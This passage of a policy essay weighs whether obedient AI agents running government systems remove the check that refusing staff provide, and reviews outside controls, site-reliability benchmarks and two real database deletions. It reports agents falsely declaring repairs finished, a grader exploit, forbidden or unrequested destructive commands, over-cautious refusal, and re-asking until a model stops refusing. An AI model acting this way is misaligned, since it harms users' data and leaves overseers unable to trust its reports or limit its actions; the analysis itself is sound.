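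The same leader may be able to replace the model. If he can try a second one that decides independently of the first, the chance that a refusal stops him falls from 10% to 1%. If he can instruct the model not to refuse, it may fall to zero. So identical copies are the better check only when he can easily replace staff but not the model.

Some government work fits neither row of the table. When each caseworker handles her own clients, her refusal protects only them. If 100 caseworkers with 40 recipients each were told to suspend everyone they handle, then at the same 10% refusal rate about ten would refuse, and some 400 of the 4,000 recipients would keep their money. Copies of one model would have a 10% chance of protecting all 4,000 and a 90% chance of protecting nobody. The average number protected is the same, but at least a few human caseworkers would almost always refuse and could tell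 someone why.

People do not decide fully independently, though. In his AXRP interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. A plotter may gather the senior officers, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as support. Office staff who expect their colleagues to comply may comply for similar reasons. If all ten made the same choice, they would stop 10% of improper orders, just like the copies, so the figure for a real office is probably between 10% and 65%. It could be higher if one person's refusal encouraged others to refuse.

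Copies of a model may not behave identically either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same request can be refused once and carried out the next time. This makes the copies behave more like independent people, but it also lets an official repeat a refused order until the model complies. Suppose a model refuses a certain improper order nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an official who asks ten times will probably succeed. Ten attempts might take a few minutes, and he can reword the request each time. A human administrator would remember the earlier requests and might call a lawyer. An agency could add similar protection to an AI agent by making a refusal block further attempts or alert someone outside the agency.

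Using different models could restore some independence. Forethought recommended that governments buy AI for military systems from several providers, mainly in case one developer had secretly trained its model to serve somebody else. Davidson imagined a military robot that one company's AI would control and another company's AI could shut down. In the invented example, two independent models would stop 19% of improper orders if both had to agree to carry out an order, compared with 10% for one model. If the official could use whichever model was willing, they would stop only 1%. An agency that buys from several companies therefore gains protection only if it requires their models to agree. Similar training might also make the models less independent than the calculation assumes.

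Davidson told AXRP that someone whose loyal systems made up only 10% of an army could succeed if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Similarly, one compliant agent with full access in an agency could complete an order even if every other agent declined to take part. To stop it, the others would have to block, reverse or report the change.

### How much of a check people provide

The calculations used an assumed rate, with each person refusing one improper order in ten, and no evidence supports that number. Human officials have often complied with such orders, as the analysts at Social Security did under pressure from their chief. Barak noted that one percent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. He used the example to show how many obedient people a dictatorship needs, but it also shows that the regime found them.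 He also mentioned the purges at the KGB, the Soviet security service, which suggest that rulers could not rely on the loyalty of even their own security services.

Arendt pointed out that regimes with almost no support sometimes last for years because nobody tests them, and she did not claim that a ruler's dependence on helpers reliably protects people. Even when officials refuse an order, their leaders can often remove them, as happened to Greg Pearre at Social Security. The human check may then only delay the order and provide a witness, though that can help a lot if a court or newspaper acts in time.

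People also refuse orders they should carry out. If each person in the ten-person example refused one lawful order in ten, together they would block 65% of lawful orders too. Unelected employees could then block most of a newly elected government's programme. Even if they recognised lawful orders better and each refused only one in a hundred, they would still block almost 10% of them. So a long chain of people who must all agree is useful only if they are good at telling an improper order from one they merely dislike.

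Schneier and Sanders accepted part of this objection. They acknowledged that AI could in theory let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly, and that some people see civil servants as a "deep state". But they worried that an authoritarian leader would be able to act just as quickly. They preferred to introduce AI gradually, to help public servants and under public oversight. Someone who thinks bureaucrats block elected governments more often than they stop abuses could accept their whole account and still welcome obedient AI administrators.

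### Why agencies might choose obedience

An AI agent does not have to do whatever its principal says. Its behaviour depends partly on how developers train and instruct it. Forethought said that AI systems "won't be slavishly loyal" to leaders by default, and expected pressure to make government systems follow laws and ethical norms. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training agents to be loyal to their principals except when an action would violate the law, partly because clearer legal responsibility would benefit companies that use the agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan likewise wrote about henchmen to argue for agents that refuse illegal orders.

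AI agents may not obey perfectly. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), it is already difficult to make them follow instructions reliably. A leader who bought agents for their obedience might find that they misread his orders or carried them out in ways he didn't intend. Still, he could correct an honest misunderstanding by giving the order again, so this unreliability would do little to protect the people his orders affect.

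Forethought gave several reasons why governments might choose obedient AI. Loyal systems serve leaders' immediate goals, so leaders benefit from them even if they have no plans to seize power. Leaders also have legitimate authority, so a demand that government AI follow the president's orders can sound like ordinary constitutional practice. In an emergency, a government may install systems quickly and with little scrutiny.

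It is also hard to specify when an agent should refuse. Its designers would have to decide how much legal risk it may take and what it should do when two authorities disagree about the law or when it lacks the facts to judge. An agent that is too cautious will refuse ordinary work, and managers will have a good argument for removing the restriction. In another of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company propose ethical limits for a new system, and management rejects them because they would reduce productivity.

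An agency's human employees may refuse an order whether or not its leaders want them to, because they have their own consciences, fears and contacts in the press. With AI agents, someone has to decide to include the ability to refuse, and the official who buys the system may be the person that ability is supposed to restrain.

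## The view that lawful orders should be carried out and checked from outside

Someone has to choose the grounds on which an AI agent can refuse orders, and that person may be unelected. Some defenders of democratic government conclude that neither software nor staff should be able to veto an elected government's lawful orders. In their view, an administrator who dislikes an order may argue against it, consult a lawyer or resign, but may not quietly fail to carry it out. A court can stop the order if it is illegal, legislators can change the law behind it, auditors can expose it, and voters can remove whoever gave it.

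Few people who hold this view would want staff to carry out a plainly criminal order. American employees who refuse to break the law already have legal protection, as the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) note in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. Orders are harder to deal with when their legality is still in doubt at the time someone has to act on them. One example is the false death entries at the Social Security Administration, which the agency's lawyers opposed and the White House defended.

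### Why an elected government might expect obedience

Voters choose a government, and the government directs its officials. An administrator who blocks a lawful order puts her judgement above that of voters who did not choose her and cannot remove her. The political scientist Herman Finer defended this chain of command in a dispute with Carl Friedrich in 1940 and 1941. Friedrich relied heavily on officials' professional standards to keep them responsible. Finer argued in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* that elected representatives should direct and correct officials, because an official who answers only to his conscience has nobody to tell him when he is wrong.

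Unelected officials can abuse their power too. National Review (2019) gave the example of J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation for decades. The magazine argued that both politicians and officials are tempted to misuse authority, but voters can remove only the politicians. In *Thoughts on Civil Service Reform*, the legal scholar Cass (2024) put the US federal government's full-time civilian workforce at roughly 2.2 million. All but about 4,500 have civil service protection, so a new president can freely replace about one in 500.

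Cass's father was one of the protected officials, a deputy undersecretary at the Department of Labor. He offered to resign every time the department's political leaders changed, and the new leaders always asked him to stay because he knew how its programmes worked. Cass contrasted him with the civil servants in the British comedy *Yes Minister*, who agree to everything their minister wants and then do as they please.

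The comedy illustrates a second argument, about secrecy. If an administrator refuses openly, her superior can answer her and a court can settle the matter, but nobody can answer a refusal disguised as a technical delay. René Carmille's stalling in Vichy France depended on such a disguise, but an official could use the same method to keep a lawful benefit from people he dislikes. Persuasion's *The Problem of the Mad King* acknowledges a huge record of bureaucrats deliberately working slowly, hiding projects from their superiors and sometimes defying them. It also finds most of the examples collected by James Sherk, an advocate of weaker job protection, fairly trivial. In one, agency lawyers failed to write briefs on time and their new bosses had to write them.

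Security is another reason to distrust giving insiders a veto. Anyone with enough access to block an improper payment can usually also divert a legitimate one, and the NSA planned to cut the number of its system administrators because of a similar worry.

The last argument is that if staff reshape orders while carrying them out, voters can't tell whether a policy failed because it was a bad idea or because somebody sabotaged it. This concern is not confined to one party. *Restoring Accountability to the Executive Branch*, by the lawyer Howard (2020), opens with a remark by Joe Biden that democracy runs on accountability. Obedient AI agents would strengthen the argument, because a president whose instructions took effect exactly as he gave them could not blame a disloyal bureaucracy, though he might still blame the software.

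The evidence that political control brings accountability is mixed. Research described by Cambridge University Press, based partly on internal policy memoranda, found that officials with weaker job protection were more likely to follow the president's priorities, though this had drawbacks. The legal scholar Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, cites other work in which an agency's capacity mattered more than presidential control to whether a president achieved his aims. He adds that the public does not see presidential control as promoting accountability. Don Moynihan, who studies public administration, argues in *"Unelected Bureaucrats" Are More Accountable Than You Think* that democratic values and procedures already constrain public servants more than people realise.

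Bednar uses the point about capacity to defend experienced career staff. Capable AI agents would weaken that defence, because a president could then have an agency that was both competent and obedient.

### The constitutional version

In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection, because keeping them did not fit his priorities. A statute allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that this limit was unconstitutional.

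The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. He cannot do this alone, so other people use his power on his behalf. If he could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes, and voters could not fairly hold him responsible. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

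Roberts drew on *Federalist* No. 70, in which Alexander Hamilton warned that several people in charge tend to conceal one another's faults. Hamilton thought a single executive would give the public an opportunity of "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust". His argument for concentrating power therefore assumes that people can find out how the executive has used it.

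A database administrator ranks far below an FTC commissioner. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left open whether a president can directly remove officials appointed by agency leaders. Bednar thinks the ruling is best read as covering only the most senior officers. But Roberts wrote more broadly of "subordinates", and the law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that this language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

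In the first case to test this, a federal judge upheld the job protection of a former chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth defend that decision in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (2026). They argue that a president who can't dismiss lower officials at will still controls them through the chain of command, because a superior can override their decisions. Obedient AI agents would make it even easier to override them.

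The Court did not give presidents a right to have illegal orders carried out. Roberts wrote that the president "is not all powerful", and the Constitution requires presidents to execute the laws. Congress could probably require government agents to refuse clearly illegal orders without contradicting the ruling, though the Court has not considered such a law.

The Trump administration had already applied the argument to career staff. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, issued a regulation that took effect in March 2026. The regulation, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), allows agencies to move jobs that influence policy into a category without the usual dismissal procedures or appeals. OPM wanted to free presidents from "antidemocratic, unaccountable bureaucratic resistance". About 94% of the comments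 it received opposed the proposal, although commenters are not a representative sample of voters.

The Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, normally enforces the ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. For jobs in the new category, the employing agencies will enforce it themselves, according to OPM (2026), and this also fits badly with a theory that relies on outside checks.

Cass supports more presidential control over staff, but he also wants Congress and the courts to narrow the policymaking powers the president controls. An agency whose staff cannot refuse an order is less dangerous if the law limits what it can be ordered to do.

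### Outside checks for an administrative agent

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters, and some of them want it to have a large role. But they expect AI to strengthen the executive branch against Congress and the courts unless lawmakers act. In their research agenda, they ask how those two branches could keep up with the executive. The agenda lists research questions, so the mechanisms described here are untested ways its suggestions might work on an administrative agent.

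**Reports to Congress.** O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send committees real-time updates, report wrongdoing to Congress or answer subpoenas automatically. The simplest design requires no judgement from the agent. A separate program reads each command before it runs and sends a notice if the command meets a fixed condition, such as deleting more than 1,000 records. The notice includes the number of records, the official who gave the instruction and his stated reason.

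A fixed condition for reporting orders is easy to test, but it also catches routine work. If an agency makes 200 large changes a day, the committee receives 1,000 notices in a working week and may stop reading them. If the threshold is 1,000 records, an official could also avoid triggering a notice by deleting 999 at a time. An agent that reported only suspicious orders would send fewer notices, but someone would have to train it to recognise such orders, which brings back the dispute over who chooses the grounds on which it acts.

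These reports would have to replace leaks. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to build government agents to protect secrets, and officials may give the agents controversial work for that reason. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because soldiers or employees spoke up. A person who leaks picks one improper order out of thousands and can explain why it matters. The public could not learn which order was improper, or why it mattered, from a count of deleted records.

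People may also be speaking up less. Bednar cites a recent survey in which 22.5% of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In a 2024 survey with a similar question, the figure was 72%.

An agent can obey court orders automatically only if software can read them. A court could publish each order with a digital signature, a code that proves who issued the order and that nobody has altered it. Before each change the agent makes, a program would check the signature, compare the order with the affected records and stop the change if the order forbids it.

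A ban on deleting anything from a named database would be easy to apply, but if an order protects everyone in a certain legal situation, somebody must first work out which records are theirs. The program must also detect when a higher court suspends an order, and it needs strong protection against forgery, because a forged order could stop an agency's payments.

The executive may also claim that an order doesn't apply. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the same agenda from O'Keefe's institute, LawAI, lists recent strains on existing checks. Preliminary injunctions, which stop a policy while a case continues, have become harder to obtain. The executive branch has also made more use of opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to effectively immunise legally dubious actions. If an agent treated those opinions as the final authority on the law, the executive could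 use one to override a judge's ruling.

**Independent audit of logs.** An auditor needs a log that the agency cannot secretly rewrite. Engineers can add a fingerprint to each entry, a short code calculated from the entire previous entry. If somebody changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. An agency that holds the entire log could still alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the system should also send the newest fingerprint to an outside auditor every few minutes.

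The auditor can use the fingerprints to detect whether the log was later rewritten, without learning its contents. This partly answers a question on the agenda about how to audit government AI without exposing sensitive information. If the agency destroys the log, however, the fingerprints prove only that it existed. The auditor would need an encrypted copy to recover the contents, and a court could hold the key.

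The log must also connect each action to a person. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI agents could act online without revealing that they work for the government, for example when hacking a rival politician. Inside an agency's own database, a separate login for each agent and a record of every instruction would solve most of the problem, but an official who wanted to hide his part could still use an unregistered agent.

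It also matters who reads the log. Inspectors general investigate agencies from within the executive branch, and LawAI's list includes mass firings of them. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so an agency head cannot dismiss its auditors.

**Conditions on procurement.** Congress could refuse to fund any administrative agent that lacked these features. An outside auditor would try the product before an agency bought it, for example by asking it to delete test records covered by a court order. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how anyone could be sure a product has no backdoor that makes it break the law in certain circumstances. One test would not rule out a backdoor, particularly if the vendor later replaced the model. Congress's funding conditions would have the force of law, unlike restrictions that a supplier sets for its own product.

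### A deletion that takes nine minutes

Suppose 60,000 people have appealed against the suspension of their benefits. An official tells the agency's AI agent to delete their appeal files, citing a rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. The agent takes two minutes to find the files and write the commands, six minutes to delete the files at 10,000 a minute, and one minute to erase the backup. After nine minutes, the agency no longer has the evidence those people submitted.

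A court can act only after someone has found out about the order, prepared a case and persuaded a judge. Suppose lawyers need two days to file an emergency request and the judge rules a day later. If nobody tells the appellants, six weeks may pass before they ask why they have no hearing date.

```
if nobody tells them:    42 days + 2 days + 1 day = 45 days
with immediate notice:    0 days + 2 days + 1 day =  3 days
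deletion and backup:                                9 minutes
```

| Outside check | When it could act | What it would need to save the files |
|---|---|---|
| New court order | After 3 days with notice, 45 without | Files that the agency can still recover |
| Court order already in force | Before the first deletion | A judge who foresaw the danger, and software that obeys the order |
| Notice to a congressional committee | Within seconds | Somebody who reads it at once and can get the deletion stopped |
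| Inspector general or auditor | Probably weeks later | A copy of the files outside the agency, since a log shows only what happened |
| Condition on procurement | Before the agency buys the agent | A rule that covers bulk deletion, and an agent that cannot bypass it |
| Election | Up to four years later | Voters who know about the deletion and care enough to act on it |

Only the existing court order and the procurement condition could prevent the loss, because both were in place before the official gave his instruction. The other checks might lead to punishment or compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such remedies are hard to obtain against the federal government and may be completely inadequate.

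Courts can rule too late to reverse an order's effects, even when people carry out the order at human speed. Bednar describes a case in which Judge William Alsup ordered the Trump administration to reinstate thousands of probationary employees it had fired, but the Supreme Court suspended his order while the case continued. Alsup later ruled that the firings were unlawful, but he refused to reinstate the employees because many had found other work and their agencies had changed.

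### Giving the courts more time

Defenders of outside checks can reply that the nine minutes are a design choice. Many databases can hide a deleted file from ordinary users while keeping its contents until a later date. The law could require a 14-day wait before permanent deletion, but the wait would protect the appellants only if somebody also told them about the deletion. With immediate notice, the judge's order would arrive on the third day, and the agency could restore every file. Without notice, the order would arrive on the forty-fifth day, a month after the files had gone.

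Notice should go to the appellants or their lawyers as well as to Congress, because the appellants have a direct injury they can take to court, while a congressional committee would first have to find someone who could sue. Emailing 60,000 people costs the agency almost nothing.

Other changes are harder to reverse. An agency can restore a suspended payment after two weeks, but by then the recipient may have lost her home. If the law instead delayed the suspension, the agency would keep paying people who were not entitled to the money. A two-week delay in suspending payments of $300 a week to each of 4,000 people would cost up to $2.4 million, and the agency might never recover the money from those who had committed fraud. A legislature might reasonably require a long wait for deletions and a shorter one for payments.

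The 14-day wait would need an exception for emergencies. An administrator who finds attackers copying a database cannot wait that long to close their accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues expect fast-moving AI threats to make governments rely more on emergency powers, so officials might use the exception often. A narrower exception could let an agency lock accounts or isolate a server immediately but still require the wait before it permanently deletes data.

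Congress has more freedom to impose some of these measures than others. Cass notes that courts have accepted its power to set agencies' decision-making procedures, which would probably cover a compulsory delay. Congress could probably hold copies of the logs as well. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished executive power from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which can support Congress's own work. But the Court also cited its 1983 decision against legislative vetoes, which let Congress block executive actions without passing a law. A committee could therefore receive notice of the deletion and keep the evidence, but it probably could not have the power to stop the agent.

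The waiting period would be a setting in a file, and an agent with approval rights could change it as easily as it changed a skip list. To make the delay reliable, someone outside the agency would have to hold the only credentials that permit permanent deletion. That person would be another system administrator who could refuse an order, but one employed by a court.

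## Whether agents can run government systems without people

People who fear obedient AI administrators and those who propose outside checks on them both assume that agents can do administrators' work. A third view is that they can't, at least for now, and that agencies will therefore have to keep people who understand their systems. Those people could still question an improper order, even if agencies hadn't kept them for that purpose.

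### The case that people will stay

System administration is continuous, unlike a programming task such as building a new feature, which ends when the work is handed over. The systems run all night, and the payment database may fail while the administrator is still dealing with a full disk. A careless repair can also cause a fault the following week. An agent that solves most problems one at a time might still fail at this work, because its mistakes would pile up.

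Government systems can also be very old. An agency may have calculated pensions with the same program for forty years, and the program may contain an exception that somebody added after a court case and never explained in writing. An agent can find the exception in the code, but it can't learn from the code why the exception exists or whether it still matters. Infrastructure as code helps only after someone has described the old system accurately.

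Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. Ajay Phogat, a technology adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep people involved. Quoted in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, and said "you are still responsible for the consequences". But an agency could name a senior official to answer for everything its agents do, without that official understanding the system or reviewing any of their changes. Whether skilled administrators stay depends more on what agents can do than on the need for accountability.

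### Repairing one failure at a time

Researchers have tested agents on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. They set up a working application, break it on purpose and give an agent the access it needs to fix the fault. The applications run on Kubernetes, widely used software that spreads a program's parts over many machines and uses reconciliation loops to keep them running.

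*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) gave agents 90 such problems, with up to half an hour for each. An agent had to explain the cause and then restore the service. Two of the agents tested were coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. The third, Stratus, was designed for this kind of repair and ran with either Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5.

Claude Code did best, explaining and repairing 60.7% of the failures. Its success rate fell to 53.7% when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances like those in real systems. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 succeeded on about 27% with or without the disturbances.

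Most of the problems resembled those in earlier tests. On the 13 that involved new kinds of failure, Claude Code's success rate was 28.2%. In one of these, a machine sometimes failed to read data from its disk. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling and never proposed examining the disk. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, though, and Claude Code's success rate on them even rose to 48.7% with the added disturbances.

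Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and model. Some recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy, while others kept trying fixes until the system recovered. This is useful during an overnight outage, but an agency that relied on it would accumulate changes nobody could explain, and its systems would become even harder for a newcomer to understand.

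### Knowing when a repair is finished

Stronger models have appeared since then. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but none from Google. The researchers set 20 tasks with a one-hour limit and ran 3,000 trials. Thirteen tasks used an office messaging application that they had built to resemble Slack. The other seven used two open-source products, one for online shops and one for business administration.

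After an agent reported that it had finished, the researchers' software kept sending traffic for three minutes. It also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked for changes the task did not allow. The agent passed only if the service had recovered, the repair held and the agent had stayed within its limits.

At its best setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 64% or 65% of its trials (the paper's abstract and conclusion differ slightly). Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59%, Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The older Claude Opus 5 passed 36%, 18 percentage points less than Opus 5.5. More reasoning made much less difference than that. Across the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled. An average attempt by Astra cost $3.28,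 far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

Agents usually made their first correct change within a few minutes. But of the 1,638 trials in which the agent made every change in the reference solution, 41% still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of jobs was still waiting. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already corrected.

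Agents often reported that they had finished a job when they had not. In the tasks with several faults, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete. Across all tasks, 448 failures involved a change that the task did not permit, most often to a part of the system other than the one with the fault. Fu and colleagues also counted a trial as failed if a model kept refusing it on cybersecurity grounds. In an earlier version of their test, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own code on the machine that did the grading.

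### Ninety minutes of overlapping faults

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents can keep a system running while new faults keep arriving. About sixty faults arrive over an hour, at an increasing rate, followed by half an hour with no new ones. The test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and about six are active at once. Some faults come from code changes that passed the usual tests before deployment.

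The test wakes the agent every two minutes, shows it all the alerts so far and gives it 110 seconds to work. The agent can keep notes between turns. It has to work out which alerts belong to the same fault, find the cause, and repair it in time. It earns up to one point per fault:

```
points = (grouped + grouped × located + grouped × located × repaired) / 3
```

Each word in the formula equals 1 if the agent succeeded at that stage and 0 if it failed. The final score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100. An agent that attempts a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, loses half its score, but no agent attempted one.

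Suppose an agent faces 60 faults. It groups the alerts correctly for 45, also locates the cause of 30 of those, and repairs one. Its score is 100 × (45 + 30 + 1) / 180, or about 42. The best actual score, 41.3, also came mostly from grouping alerts and locating causes, not from repairs.

| Method | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired in time | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
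| Fixed rules, no AI model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Tian and colleagues tested nine AI methods, each with two models, against their own set of fixed rules. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and the fixed rules beat 17 of the 18 AI combinations. The one combination that did better used Keep-agent, which itself uses fixed rules to group alerts and calls the AI model once per turn. With Kimi K2.5, four of the AI methods left users with noticeably worse service than if nobody had touched the system, but the same four improved service with GPT-5.6 Luna.

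In one case, Claude Code correctly identified the faulty service, which only needed to be restored to its previous version. It first tried two settings changes, which had no effect, and then a patch, which the test's safety rules blocked. It restored the old version only two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

Tian and colleagues deliberately made these conditions harsher than an ordinary night shift. One agent fully handled none of the faults in the long runs but 16.7% in runs with only five faults, although those runs differed in other ways too. Tian and colleagues also kept the cost of each run below $8 and tested only two models, neither among the leaders on Incident-Arena. Astra or Opus 5.5 might do considerably better.

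### What the tests leave out

| Test | Best result | Newest models tested? | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | 60.7% of failures explained and repaired | No | Long periods of operation, and checks that a repair survives a restart |
| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | 64–65% of trials passed | Yes, except Google's | A stream of new incidents, and cases where the right action is to change nothing |
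| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | 41.3 out of 100 | No | The strongest models, and operation for more than 90 minutes |

All three tests use modern applications on Kubernetes. Fu and colleagues accepted open-source products only if they had good enough documentation, which would exclude a forty-year-old pension program that only its programmers understand. An agent's score on these tests may therefore overstate how well it would manage an old government system.

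The scores also mean little without a human score to compare them with, since human engineers might also struggle with sixty faults in an hour. Fu and colleagues cite one such comparison, from a test on live databases called DBA-Bench. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the cases, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. Database administration is the work closest to the payment orders and death records discussed earlier.

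An invented agency with 500 incidents a year shows how much work an agent might leave for people:

```
agent repairs 65%:  500 × 0.35 = 175 incidents left
agent repairs 99%:  500 × 0.01 =   5 incidents left
```

If agents successfully resolve 65% of an agency's 500 incidents a year, the agency still needs a skilled team. It also needs a way to find the 175 failures, because agents often declare bad repairs complete. At 99%, the agency might keep two people for the five hardest incidents of the year, and they would get little practice in between.

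### An improper order is an easier job

The poor results on sustained operation support the prediction that agencies will keep some administrators. They don't show that those administrators will see an improper order before it takes effect. An agent only has to edit one line in a file to suspend payments to 4,000 people. It doesn't have to handle sixty faults at the same time, and if the edit fails, the official can tell it to try again.

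An agency could therefore keep engineers for serious failures and let agents make routine changes. It would look well staffed, but the engineers would have no particular reason to open the skip list.

Unreliable agents could also make an improper order more harmful. Fu and colleagues mention research in which coding agents given vague instructions exceeded their limits in 56% to 68% of runs. An order to stop paying everyone on a list, for example, doesn't specify what to do about a spouse who shares an account with someone on it. A human administrator would probably ask, but an agent might suspend payments to both people.

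### How an agent deleted a course platform

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. The developer who ran the platform, writing as alexeyondata, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

He managed the platform with Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool. Terraform compares the engineer's description of the intended infrastructure with a state file, its record of the machines and databases it controls.

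1. The developer wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud. His agent, Claude Code, recommended a separate setup. He added the site to the platform's existing setup instead, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the platform and began to build a second copy of everything.
3. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only those.
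4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. He didn't notice.
5. The agent had been deleting duplicates one by one. It now proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to him, and he let it continue.
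6. The command deleted the production database, the network and the servers. The automatic backups went with them.

He paid for faster support that night. Amazon's staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his account, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had more than 1.9 million rows.

Undocumented knowledge makes old systems hard to hand over, and the missing state file caused a similar problem here, even though the system was modern and its owner was present. He knew that the platform existed, but the record of it was on another computer. The agent could have caught the mistake by comparing the list of duplicates with what the command was about to delete. The owner could also have caught it by reading the plan, and he wrote that the incident was his own fault.

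### How an agent deleted a rental company's data

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The article relies on a public post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, so it mainly gives his side.

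Crane's company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When it found credentials that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It assumed the deletion would affect only staging, but that single command removed the production database and the backups on the same volume.

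The agent ran a destructive command that nobody had requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and should have asked him first. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a convincing confession whether or not it is accurate.

PocketOS still had a full backup from three months earlier. Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings for the missing months from payment records, calendars and emails.

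### The agent's mistake and the system around it

In both cases, the agent made a bad decision, and the permissions and backups turned it into a disaster.

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's error | Used a command that deletes everything in order to remove a few duplicates | Deleted storage without checking what it held |
| Permissions | The agent could delete production, and Terraform ran without asking for confirmation | Access credentials worked in both staging and production, and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation |
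| Backups | Automatic copies disappeared with the database | Copies were on the same volume as the database |
| Recovery | Amazon's staff found a hidden copy | An old backup and manual work |

Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. A tired engineer could have made either mistake, and Google restricts its own engineers' access to production partly for that reason. Two disasters also don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because few people write about the times when nothing goes wrong.

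The DataTalks.Club developer responded by barring his agent from running commands or writing files. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs it himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, made backups that Terraform does not control, and turned on deletion protection. He acknowledged that someone could still turn off that protection deliberately, so it works better against accidents than against an official who wants to delete the data.

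He had a strong reason to take the work back, because he would have lost his own data. When a government's AI agent wrongly stops a payment, the claimant goes without money, and the official who chose the agent may hardly notice. An agency could therefore tolerate failures that would make a small business stop using an agent.

### What US agencies are doing

The closest published example of an administrative agent in government comes from the US Army. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command set up a task force in April 2026, which is building agents for jobs such as network analyst and has planned an entire team of them. The agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network. People check their work, retrain them, and over time let them operate on the Army's part of the defence network.

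Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none of its agents had "strayed" and that the command treats each one like a human operator in a basic role. It bases its restrictions on what people have learned about running and defending networks, and plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". As he described them, the restrictions concern cybersecurity, so an agent might earn more freedom without ever having received an improper order.

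*‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September that, according to the agency's chief information officer, nearly 200 AI bots were already running autonomously there. The agency supplies the US armed forces. The number of bots doesn't show how much authority they have.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Bot boost* describes bots at one branch, Weapons Support, though these may not be among the nearly 200. Employees with some programming training build the bots for routine work, such as notifying suppliers, retrieving proof of delivery, producing reports and sending requests to the right office. The agency says the bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for nine people, or 14 minutes per record. None of this clerical work requires control over the systems the bots run on.

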